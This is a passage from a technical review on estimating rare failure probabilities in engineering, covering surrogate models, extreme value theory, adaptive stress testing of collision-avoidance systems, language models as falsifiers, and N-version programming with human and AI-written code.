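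Engineers therefore often use the surrogate to choose which simulations to run. They begin with a few dozen slow runs and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for every untried condition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. If it predicts a margin of 1 degree in one storm, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the platform has about a 2% chance of failing there. If it predicts a margin of 0.2 degrees in another storm, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the chance of failure is 31%. The second storm is the better one to simulate next because its outcome is more uncertain. After each slow run, the engineers refit the model and choose again. When few uncertain conditions remain, they run the surrogate on millions of random storms and count the predicted failures.

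Two hours with the same average wind speed and wave height can produce different peak loads on a structure, because gusts and waves arrive in random order. *Efficient Long-Term Structural Reliability Estimation with Non-Gaussian Stochastic Models* (2025) accounts for this by fitting a Gaussian process that predicts the distribution of the load under each set of conditions instead of a single value. The method estimates a chosen percentile of the largest load over many years, and is meant for loads that are slow to calculate, such as the bending of offshore turbine blades.

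Some evidence from wind turbines suggests that choosing runs adaptively saves effort. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Engineering Structures by Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (2026), an adaptive scheme consistently beat a standard one that spreads the runs evenly when the load came from random wind. But the comparison measured how well the surrogate reproduced the variance of the load, which depends mostly on ordinary weather, so the result may not carry over to rare failures.

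A surrogate can look very accurate overall and still be useless for estimating the probability of a rare event. If the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶ and the surrogate misclassifies one safe storm in 100,000 as a failure, the estimate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 11 times the true value. Missing real failures is more dangerous. In the earlier cliff-edge example, the platform's tilt increases slowly with wave height up to 14 metres, but the platform capsizes in 15-metre waves. A surrogate fitted only to the lower waves would predict a safe tilt of 9 degrees at 15 metres, probably with a small uncertainty, so the engineers would have no reason to simulate that case.

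Some runs of the slow simulator should therefore test conditions that the surrogate predicts are safe. Helal and Elvira note that analysts combine surrogates with sampling for a similar reason, to correct the bias that a surrogate can introduce into estimates of very small probabilities. One way is to draw an importance sample near the predicted limit state, run the slow simulator on it, and use its outcomes in the estimate. This takes more simulator runs, but an error in the surrogate then mainly makes the sampling less efficient, provided the sample still reaches every important failure region.

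### The assumed distribution of the inputs

All these methods calculate the probability of failure for a given distribution of loads and strengths. If that distribution is wrong, even perfect sampling gives a precise estimate of the wrong probability. The resulting error can be far larger than any sampling error, because rare failures depend on the tail of the distribution, where data are scarce.

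The table compares a normal distribution with a scaled Student t distribution that has four degrees of freedom and the same average and standard deviation. The Student t has a similar bell shape but heavier tails.

| Load, in standard deviations above average | Chance of exceeding it, normal | Chance of exceeding it, Student t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.66% | 5 |
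| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 76 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.06 × 10⁻³ | 3,700 |

At two standard deviations, the distributions give almost the same probability of failure. At five, the probabilities differ by a factor of 3,700, and a structure that seemed to fail once in 3.5 million years fails about once in 950 years. The sampler from the earlier example would have estimated the incorrect 3.5-million-year figure to within 10% after 570 runs.

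The data may not be enough to tell which distribution is right. With 32 yearly maximum loads, the chance of seeing none more than three standard deviations above the mean is 96% under the normal distribution and 81% under the Student t, so an engineer should expect to see no such load under either distribution.

Engineers can at least check how much the choice of f matters. If they have saved the results of an importance sample, they can replace f with another plausible distribution and recalculate the weights without rerunning the simulator. This works only if the saved cases reach far enough into the new distribution's tail. In the earlier example, only about one draw in 740 is above 8, but under the Student t about a sixth of all failures are, so reusing those draws would usually underestimate the failure probability. A wider sampling distribution would have avoided this.

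### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory replaces the guess about the tail with a family of shapes that has a mathematical justification. The idea is to ignore ordinary weather and look only at values above a high threshold u. For a wide class of distributions, the amount y by which a value exceeds the threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

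The scale σ describes how far a typical value goes past the threshold, and the shape ξ describes the tail. If ξ is negative, there is a maximum that no value can exceed. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ) and the tail falls off quickly. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. A normal distribution has a shape of 0 and the Student t in the table has a shape of 0.25, and this difference largely explains the factor of 3,700. A related formula, the generalised extreme value distribution, applies to the largest value in each year.

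The shape parameter is hard to estimate. For example, if a 32-year record contains 64 storms with waves above 8 metres, two a year, and the fitted scale is 1 metre, the standard error of the shape is about 0.12. If the best estimate is 0, both −0.1 and 0.1 are plausible. The table shows the wave heights that each shape implies.

| Shape ξ | Wave exceeded once in 50 years | Wave exceeded once in 10,000 years |
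|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 11.7 m | 14.3 m |
| 0 | 12.6 m | 17.9 m |
| 0.1 | 13.8 m | 24.9 m |

The 50-year wave is known to within about 2 metres. The 10,000-year wave, which corresponds to the target of 10⁻⁴ a year, could be anywhere in a range of more than 10 metres. Halving the standard error would take four times as many storms, or 128 years of records. Physics can narrow the range sooner. For example, waves break when they are too high for the water depth, so an engineer may be able to rule out the top of the range at a shallow site.

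The theory also makes demands on the kind of data, not just the amount:

- Each exceedance should come from a separate event. Twenty hourly readings from one storm tell the engineer little more than the highest of them, and treating them as 20 storms makes the result look too certain.
- The threshold has to be high enough for the formula to apply, but low enough to leave a useful number of storms. Engineers usually try several thresholds and check that the fitted shape stays about the same.
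- The climate that produced the record should resemble the one the platform will face. If storms are becoming stronger, the fit has to include the trend.
- The record should contain the kind of event that could cause the failure. If winter storms supply nearly all the high waves in a record, it says little about typhoons.

A floating platform also responds to several loads at once, so separate estimates for wind and waves are not enough. Suppose the design wind and the design wave each have a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in a given year. The chance of both in the same year is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 100 if the same storms always bring both. Engineers can judge which figure is closer to the truth only from the few years on record in which the wind, the waves or both were extreme.

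Engineers can also apply extreme value theory to simulated results. They might run a few hundred simulations of severe storms, take the highest mooring tension from each, and extrapolate to a tension that none of them reached. This saves many runs, but it assumes that the platform behaves the same way beyond the simulated range. That assumption fails if a mooring line goes slack and then snaps tight, or if a compartment begins to flood. Engineers should therefore also run a few simulations at the extreme conditions, even if those are too few to estimate a probability.

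For the floating foundation, a single failure probability with a 10% sampling error would hide most of the uncertainty. The developer could instead report the probability for each plausible tail shape and state the sampling error separately. If even the highest probability is below 10⁻⁴ a year, the choice of tail does not affect the decision. If only the lowest is below that threshold, more simulation will not help, and the developer needs better site data or a stronger platform.

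## Searching for failures on purpose

Engineers can use a search algorithm to find the failure regions needed for importance sampling. The algorithm uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one.

### Three tasks with different answers

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any conditions that make a system break a requirement, most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable of those conditions, and failure probability estimation adds up the probability of all of them.

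Suppose the floating foundation can capsize in the following ways.

| Cause | Distinct scenarios | Yearly probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mooring lines break in a severe storm while a hatch is open | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| A crew leaves a hatch open before an ordinary storm | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Waves of a certain height, period and direction make the platform resonate | 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |

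The platform's total failure probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, above the target of 10⁻⁴, and resonance accounts for 91% of it. A falsification algorithm could stop at the broken mooring lines, but preventing that failure would barely change the total. A search for the most likely failure would return the open hatch, whose probability of 10⁻⁵ is a tenth of the target and could wrongly suggest that the platform meets it. An accurate estimate of the total would show that the platform falls short, but engineers could not tell from it alone that they should change the hull rather than the hatch.

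### Turning a requirement into a number

Falsification starts with a requirement that a computer can check. Engineers often write it in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements over time. If the pressure p in a vessel must not exceed 3 bar during the first 10 seconds, they write

G[0,10] (p ≤ 3)

where G means "at every moment in this interval". A plain pass or fail gives a search little guidance, because nearly every run passes. The search therefore uses the requirement's robustness, which for this limit is the smallest margin at any time:

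ρ = min (3 − p(t)), taken over all t from 0 to 10

Here are two short runs, with the pressure in bar.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, pressure | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 | |
| Run A, margin | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Run B, pressure | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 | |
| Run B, margin | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

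Run A meets the requirement and run B violates it. A robustness of exactly zero is inconclusive, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026). The calculation also misses any spike between two readings.

An optimiser then varies the inputs, such as the pump speed and valve timing, to push the robustness below zero. Robustness often has many local minima, where every small change makes the result safer even though a failure exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing, one of the methods surveyed by Corso and colleagues, sometimes accepts a change that raises the robustness to escape these minima.

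Mixed units can make the optimiser focus on the wrong quantity. Suppose the pressure must stay below 3 bar and the pump below 3,000 revolutions per minute. A run that peaks at 2.8 bar and 2,950 revolutions per minute has margins of 0.2 and 50. The robustness of the combined requirement is the smaller number, 0.2, so the optimiser works on the pressure, even though the pump is within 2% of its limit and the pressure is 7% away. Dividing each margin by its limit solves the problem here, but Corso and colleagues point out that such scaling generally requires knowing each quantity's range, which engineers may not know in advance.

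### Adaptive stress testing

Minimising robustness leads the search towards the most severe violation, which may be extremely improbable. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method that looks for the most likely failure instead. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The developers of ACAS X modelled encounters between aircraft as a decision problem, solved it by computer and stored the solution in a large lookup table, rather than writing the rules by hand.

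The search works as follows:

1. Engineers connect the search program to the simulator as a black box. The program can restart an encounter and advance it step by step, but it cannot see inside ACAS X, which the FAA supplied as compiled code.
2. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, in this case the pilots' manoeuvres. It does so by choosing a random seed, a number that fixes which manoeuvre the simulator draws from a statistical model of real flights. The same seeds always replay the same encounter.
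3. The simulator returns the likelihood of that manoeuvre and whether the aircraft came too close.
4. The program adds the logarithm of the likelihood to the encounter's score. A near-collision earns a large bonus at the end. If there was none, the program subtracts the closest distance between the aircraft, so a near miss scores better than a wide one.
5. A tree search decides which seeds to try next. It favours opening moves that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and completes each encounter at random.
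6. After a fixed number of encounters, the program returns the one with the highest score.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, together contribute −6.9 to the score. One disturbance with a probability of 0.0001, followed by two with a probability of 0.9 each, contributes a total of −9.4. If both sequences cause a near-collision, the search ranks the three moderately unusual events higher.

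Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions, which they defined as aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With two aircraft, they simulated 2,000 encounters from each of 100 starting positions. The search found near mid-air collisions from 18 of those positions, while random simulation with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft, the search found them from 25 of 100 starting positions.

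In one case, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second reaction time, so the pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below. In some of the three-aircraft cases, the aircraft sent each other conflicting messages and all received the same climb instruction, so they approached each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem, so its rediscovery is some evidence that the search can find real faults.

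The method can also compare two versions of a product, which helps when a design loop has just revised one. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and the older system, TCAS, with the same seeds and rewarded encounters in which only one failed. Among the 27,000 highest-reward encounters from 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 in which only ACAS X failed. The reverse search found 39 in which only TCAS failed. The difference agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions, but the counts are not accident rates.

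### AdaStress and later work

NASA's Ames Research Center turned the method into an open-source package called AdaStress. It connects to the user's simulator and supplies the learning algorithms, according to documentation on JuliaHub. NASA also describes a component that looks for patterns across many failures to help explain them.

Agogino's *AI Verification Tools* presents a test of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, as the package's case study. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbance to choose, and report a significant improvement. One advantage, which Lipkis and Agogino (2023) explain in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, is that a trained network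 can choose a disturbance in any situation, whereas a tree search has to begin again from each starting position.

In the drone tests, a failure meant coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. The disturbances were turns, climbs and changes of speed, and the simulated drones carried out each instruction after a one-second delay. Lipkis and Agogino report that the trained network caused a failure in 97% of its runs. This figure measures how well the network causes failures, not how often drones would nearly collide in service.

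The trained network can also guide importance sampling. In a simple runway example with a known failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, Lipkis and Agogino obtained an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ from 10 million samples. The standard error was large, at 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, but plain simulation would produce an average of only one failure per 2.5 trillion runs.

Other researchers have applied the approach to different products. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applies it to software under development for commercial aircraft. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) uses it on a ship's collision-avoidance system, with several other ships as adversaries.

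Ship simulators often combine models from several suppliers that keep the internal details secret. Sitorus and colleagues therefore used a neural network with memory, which can infer some of the hidden state from earlier observations. The trained network worked in different traffic situations, and they could also adapt it to another version of the collision-avoidance system. A design team could reuse such a network to look for failures after each revision instead of training one from scratch.

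### AI agents as testers

Language models are now also used to search for failures in designs. Many researchers already have them write scenarios for testing automated driving, usually with only a pass or fail result. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) also gave a language model the robustness score. The model receives the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of its last ten attempts, including the moment when the margin was smallest. It then proposes one new set of inputs, which a simulator runs.

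One requirement was that a simulated car not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Applying full throttle at the start and releasing it later gave a top speed of 119.6, and so a robustness (the margin below the limit) of 0.4. Holding full throttle throughout gave 120.2, which broke the limit. A numerical optimiser has to find by trial that the throttle makes the car faster, but a language model can infer it from the word "throttle".

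Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 21 requirements from a public competition, running ten searches for each. It matched or beat the best competing tool on 14 of them. On six, it found a violation in the first simulation of every search. The table shows some of its best and worst results. The best competing tool found a violation in all ten searches for every requirement listed.

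| System under test | GPT-5-mini, successful searches | GPT-5-mini, average simulations | Best competing tool, average simulations | Random inputs, successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, speed limit | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Neural network controller, hardest for the competing tool | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 192.3 | 0 of 10 |
| Neural network controller, basic version | 1 of 10 | 97.0 | 2.0 | 10 of 10 |
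| Car, one of the gear-change rules | 0 of 10 | – | 2.4 | 3 of 10 |
| Steam condenser | 0 of 10 | – | 45.1 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5-mini had at most 100 simulations per search and the other tools had up to 1,500, so the comparison understates GPT-5-mini's success rate. But the limit does not explain all the failures, since the best tool needed only two or three simulations to break the gear-change rule. On the basic neural network controller, even random inputs did better than GPT-5-mini, needing an average of 39 simulations. The competition problems are also public, so the model may have been trained on some of them. A new AI-generated controller would be a fairer test.

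Activity can be a poor measure of an automated attacker's success. *The Fly That Stopped* (2026) compared methods for choosing an automated attacker's next tool on computer systems with known vulnerabilities. On one target, methods that adapted to earlier results seemed to collect six times as much evidence as fixed ones, but most of this advantage came from avoiding tools that kept crashing. In one round of 75 test cases, no method captured a flag, the hidden item that proves a successful break-in.

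### How searches mislead

A search can return hundreds of failures that all have the same cause, so engineers should count distinct causes rather than failing runs. Lipkis and Agogino explain that, with enough training, the best results of adaptive stress testing are all minor variations of one failure. To find other causes, engineers can repair the first fault and search again, or reward the search for trying conditions unlike those it has already tested. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly when nobody knows where the failures are, since the cases that look hardest may not be the ones that fail.

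Engineers sometimes steer a search by hand towards failures they expect. This finds more failures, but makes the test less independent and may cause it to miss unexpected ones. A language model can introduce a similar bias, especially if its output reflects the designer's mistaken assumptions.

A search can nearly always find a failure if the disturbances have no limits. For example, no driver can avoid every car that swerves across the road at the last moment. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft, or to do the opposite of what ACAS X advised before complying. Their simulator also left out the earlier traffic alerts that would have warned the pilots, so these cases were even less likely in practice than in the simulation.

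Designing against implausible failures has drawbacks. ACAS X could intervene earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts. Sitorus and colleagues use the reward to discourage abrupt course changes, so the attacking ships behave more realistically.

A probability model can also make a realistic failure look implausible. Suppose each strong gust has a probability of 0.1 and the model treats gusts as independent. Ten in a row then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. In a real squall, one strong gust might raise the chance of another to 0.8, so the probability of all ten would be about 1.3%. A search that uses the independent model would miss this failure and return stranger ones.

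The likelihood that adaptive stress testing assigns to a failure is easy to misread as a probability. The value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ that Lee and colleagues give for one near-collision is a probability density, so it depends on the units. For 50 gusts, measuring wind in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second would make the density about 10²⁸ times smaller, though the failure would be just as likely.

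A search can find only the failures that the simulator can produce. In the ACAS X study, the sensors were free of noise and the pilots always complied after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignores the instruction. Using a surrogate model can also limit the search. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects its surrogate during the search, but a poor initial surrogate can still slow the search down.

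### What an empty search is worth

Lee and colleagues' search found no near-collision for 82 of the 100 two-aircraft starting positions. In those cases, they could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

A search that finds no failures does not bound the failure rate as random testing does. If a platform survives 100 storms drawn at random from the real distribution, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below about 3% per storm. The rule does not apply to 100 storms chosen by a search. Those storms may have tested the dangerous conditions much more thoroughly, but nobody can tell from the count alone.

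One partial answer is to measure how much of the range of conditions the search covered. Corso and colleagues describe measures of this, including dispersion, which is the distance from the most isolated untested condition to its nearest test. Tests at wave periods of 10, 15 and 20 seconds have a dispersion of 2.5 seconds. A finer grid would reduce it, but testing every combination of ten values for each of 13 factors would take 10¹³ simulations, so a search will always leave large gaps.

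Engineers can test the search more directly by putting known faults into copies of the design and checking whether it finds them with the same number of simulations. For the floating foundation, they could lower a ventilation opening by two metres in one copy and delay the turbine controller's response in another. If the search misses both, finding nothing in the real design is very weak evidence that the design has no faults.

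Every requirement in the competition problems has a known violation, so a search that finds none has missed one. GPT-5-mini found a violation in 156 of its 210 searches and missed in the other 26%. If an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new design contains a fault about as hard to find, one empty search lowers that chance to about 20%.

Repeating the same search adds little. GPT-5-mini missed the same four of the 21 requirements (19%) in all ten searches, which would almost never happen if the misses were independent. Ten searches that find nothing therefore lower the engineer's estimated chance of a violation only from 50% to about 16%. Another tool, FReaK, which fits a surrogate model and calculates which inputs should come closest to failure, found violations of all four in every search. Running a second, different method would be more useful than repeating the first.

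Estimates of how many faults a search misses, when based on planted faults, depend on how closely those faults resemble real ones. Faults that are too easy to trigger make the search look better than it is, and a tester who knows about them may steer the search towards them. With only 20 planted faults, a search that finds them all could still miss up to 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Engineers can also only plant faults within the physics the simulator models, so if it leaves out breaking waves, even a perfect score is no evidence that the search would find failures they cause.

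## Why separately made designs fail on the same inputs

Engineers install a spare pump, ask two teams for separate designs, or run a second search method in case the first one fails. AI makes extra designs and reviewers cheap compared with another team of engineers. The protection they add depends on how often they fail on the same inputs.

### The promise of redundancy

Suppose a turbine controller gives a wrong command on 1 input in 1,000. Engineers could install three separately written controllers and follow the majority, so that the turbine receives a wrong command only if at least two fail on the same input. If each fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the chance of this is

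3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.001, that is about 3 in a million.

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a voter takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes some early uses with two programs, where a disagreement triggers a safe response instead of a vote. A disagreement disconnected the system that moved the wing slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and turned the signals red on railways around Gothenburg.

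Independence would also mean that engineers need far fewer tests. By the 3/n rule, they need 3 million tests without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million inputs, but only 3,000 to show that one program fails less than once in 1,000. If two such programs failed independently, engineers could multiply their failure rates and claim one joint failure in a million. They could also use each program as the other's oracle and investigate only the inputs on which the two disagree. Neither method works if the programs make the same mistake.

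The idea of using redundancy to improve reliability came from hardware, where two pumps that wear out separately seldom fail in the same hour. Eckhardt and colleagues, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, caution that this does not follow for software, whose failures come from design faults.

### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, gave a mathematical account of why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly made version fails on input x. Two versions made independently then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

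P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the probability that two versions would both fail on an input if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with a θ of 0.1, and no version fails on the rest. A single version still fails on 1 input in 1,000.

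| Event | Probability if failures were independent | Probability when 1% of inputs are hard |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Two versions both fail | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| At least two of three fail | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All three fail | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |

Two versions fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts, because if one version fails, the input must be a hard one, and the other version has a 10% chance of failing on hard inputs. Majority voting among three versions makes failure only about 3.6 times rarer than with a single version.

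Voting can even make failure more likely. If each version has a 60% chance of failing on some input, a majority of three fails on it 65% of the time, because the versions that get it right are usually outnumbered.

Engineers rarely know how θ varies. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual because it depends on a variance that is difficult to estimate. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence when the reliability target is very strict. Confirming that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours takes as long as confirming that a single program fails that rarely.

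### Different methods and the effective number of checks

The model assumes that all versions come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions made by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has difficulty θ_B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

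Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example above, suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each method. If the same inputs are hard for both, both versions fail on 1 input in 10,000. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the rate only halves, to 1 in 20,000. Using different methods therefore nearly always helps, but the joint failure rate falls below the product of the two versions' individual rates only if the methods share fewer than 1% of their hard inputs.

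A common way to summarise overlap is the effective number of independent checks. If n estimates have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates.

| Correlation ρ | 3 checks count as | 10 checks count as | 100 checks count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
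| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Adding more checks never raises the effective number of independent checks above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two checks. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand checks are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

The formula works for averages, such as the mean of several simulators' estimates of mooring tension, but it is misleading for rare failures. In the example where 1% of inputs are hard, the failures of two versions have a correlation of only about 0.1, so the formula gives the equivalent of 1.8 independent checks. Yet the two versions fail together 100 times as often as two independent versions would.

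### Twenty-seven student programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 mainly geometric conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a reference program.

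Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives 127 as the number expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

Having programmers work at different universities did not prevent shared failures. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program written at the University of California at Irvine, some 3,000 miles away, failed on every one of those inputs. Some versions shared a recognisable mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one missed a case in which three points lie on a straight line.

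Knight and Leveson later found that programs could also fail on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. So comparing the source code of two versions is not enough to tell whether they will fail together.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the programmers had worked casually, that the problem was small, that the testing was limited, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-version study, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

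Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test whether failures coincide, and that the UCLA group had not tested this. The programs by Knight and Leveson's students also failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. Eckhardt and colleagues had also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently, in a NASA experiment with 20 versions from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's.

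Knight and Leveson's case is stronger than their critics'. A stricter process might reduce shared faults, but the critics had no measurements to show that it does. Knight and Leveson acknowledged the experiment's real limits, which were that it used a single small problem and that students wrote the programs. They also did not claim that voting was useless. Across sets of three versions, voting reduced the average failure rate from about 700 per million inputs to about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one per million.

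### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used five coding agents, programs that let a language model write, run and correct code, with 23 underlying models in all. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples and a short instruction that suggested no algorithm. Each model attempted the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others never produced a working program.

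| Result on a million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures per version | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures for a majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

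Individually, the agents' programs failed less often than the students'. But combining three programs by vote cut the students' failure rate by a factor of about 17 and the agents' by a factor of only three, so the agents' combined programs failed more often than the students'.

One geometric mistake accounts for most of this. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 1 and the circumcircle has a radius of about 5, so a program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.

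The same mistake appeared in versions written in different languages and by different agents, even though this variety was meant to prevent shared failures. Of 146 pairs of failing versions written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs written by different agents. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent with no failures in any of its admitted versions, of which there were 11. Choosing a Codex program would have been safer than voting, but engineers could not have known that without a reference program to test against.

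Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This explanation fits another pair of conditions, where an angle test can be read in two ways that give different answers in borderline cases. It fits the circle mistake less well, because that is an error in geometry.

They nevertheless conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful. They formed all 17,296 possible sets of three from the 48 versions, and 11,844 of those sets (68%) never failed in a million inputs, compared with 56% of single versions. The average number of failures fell by two-thirds, from 387 to 131.

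Most of the fall in the average comes from one very poor version. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions, including this one, failed on the same 419 inputs, and that this one also failed on about 10,000 others.

| Source of failures | Average per version | Average per majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 inputs on which 18 versions failed | 157 | 131 |
| Other failures of the worst version | 209 | Almost 0 |
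| All remaining failures | 21 | Almost 0 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures that were unique to one version. It reduced the shared failures by only about a sixth. On those inputs, a single version fails 38% of the time and a majority of three fails 31%. Without the worst version, the average would have fallen from 173 to 123, a drop of 29% instead of 66%.

The same program also makes the failures look less correlated than they are. It failed 10,469 times, so it should fail on the same inputs as other versions fairly often by chance. It accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincident failures expected if the versions failed independently. Without it, the expected number is about 31, but at least 419 of the observed coincident failures remain.

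The results come from one specification, with one attempt per combination of model and language. The launch interceptor problem has been public for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data. This could have improved the programs or caused them to share mistakes.

Voting protects well against an occasional bad version, which is useful when engineers cannot tell which version is bad. It gives little protection against a mistake that more than a third of the versions share.

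### Voting on 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they measured the gain from majority voting as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

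| Versions in the vote | Share of problems solved | Share of the independent gain, mixed models | Share of the independent gain, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Across all combinations, sets of three versions achieved 43% of the gain expected if versions failed independently, and sets of five achieved 44%. Voting among five versions raised the share of problems solved by 3 percentage points, compared with about 7 if their failures had been independent. Mixing models helped most, mixing programming languages helped somewhat, and changing the prompt made little difference.

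The gain depended heavily on which models were combined. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least similar failures, achieved 59% of the gain that independent failures would have given in sets of three, and 69% in sets of five. But no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems on which its programs had passed the basic tests, while the most reliable pair reached 97%.

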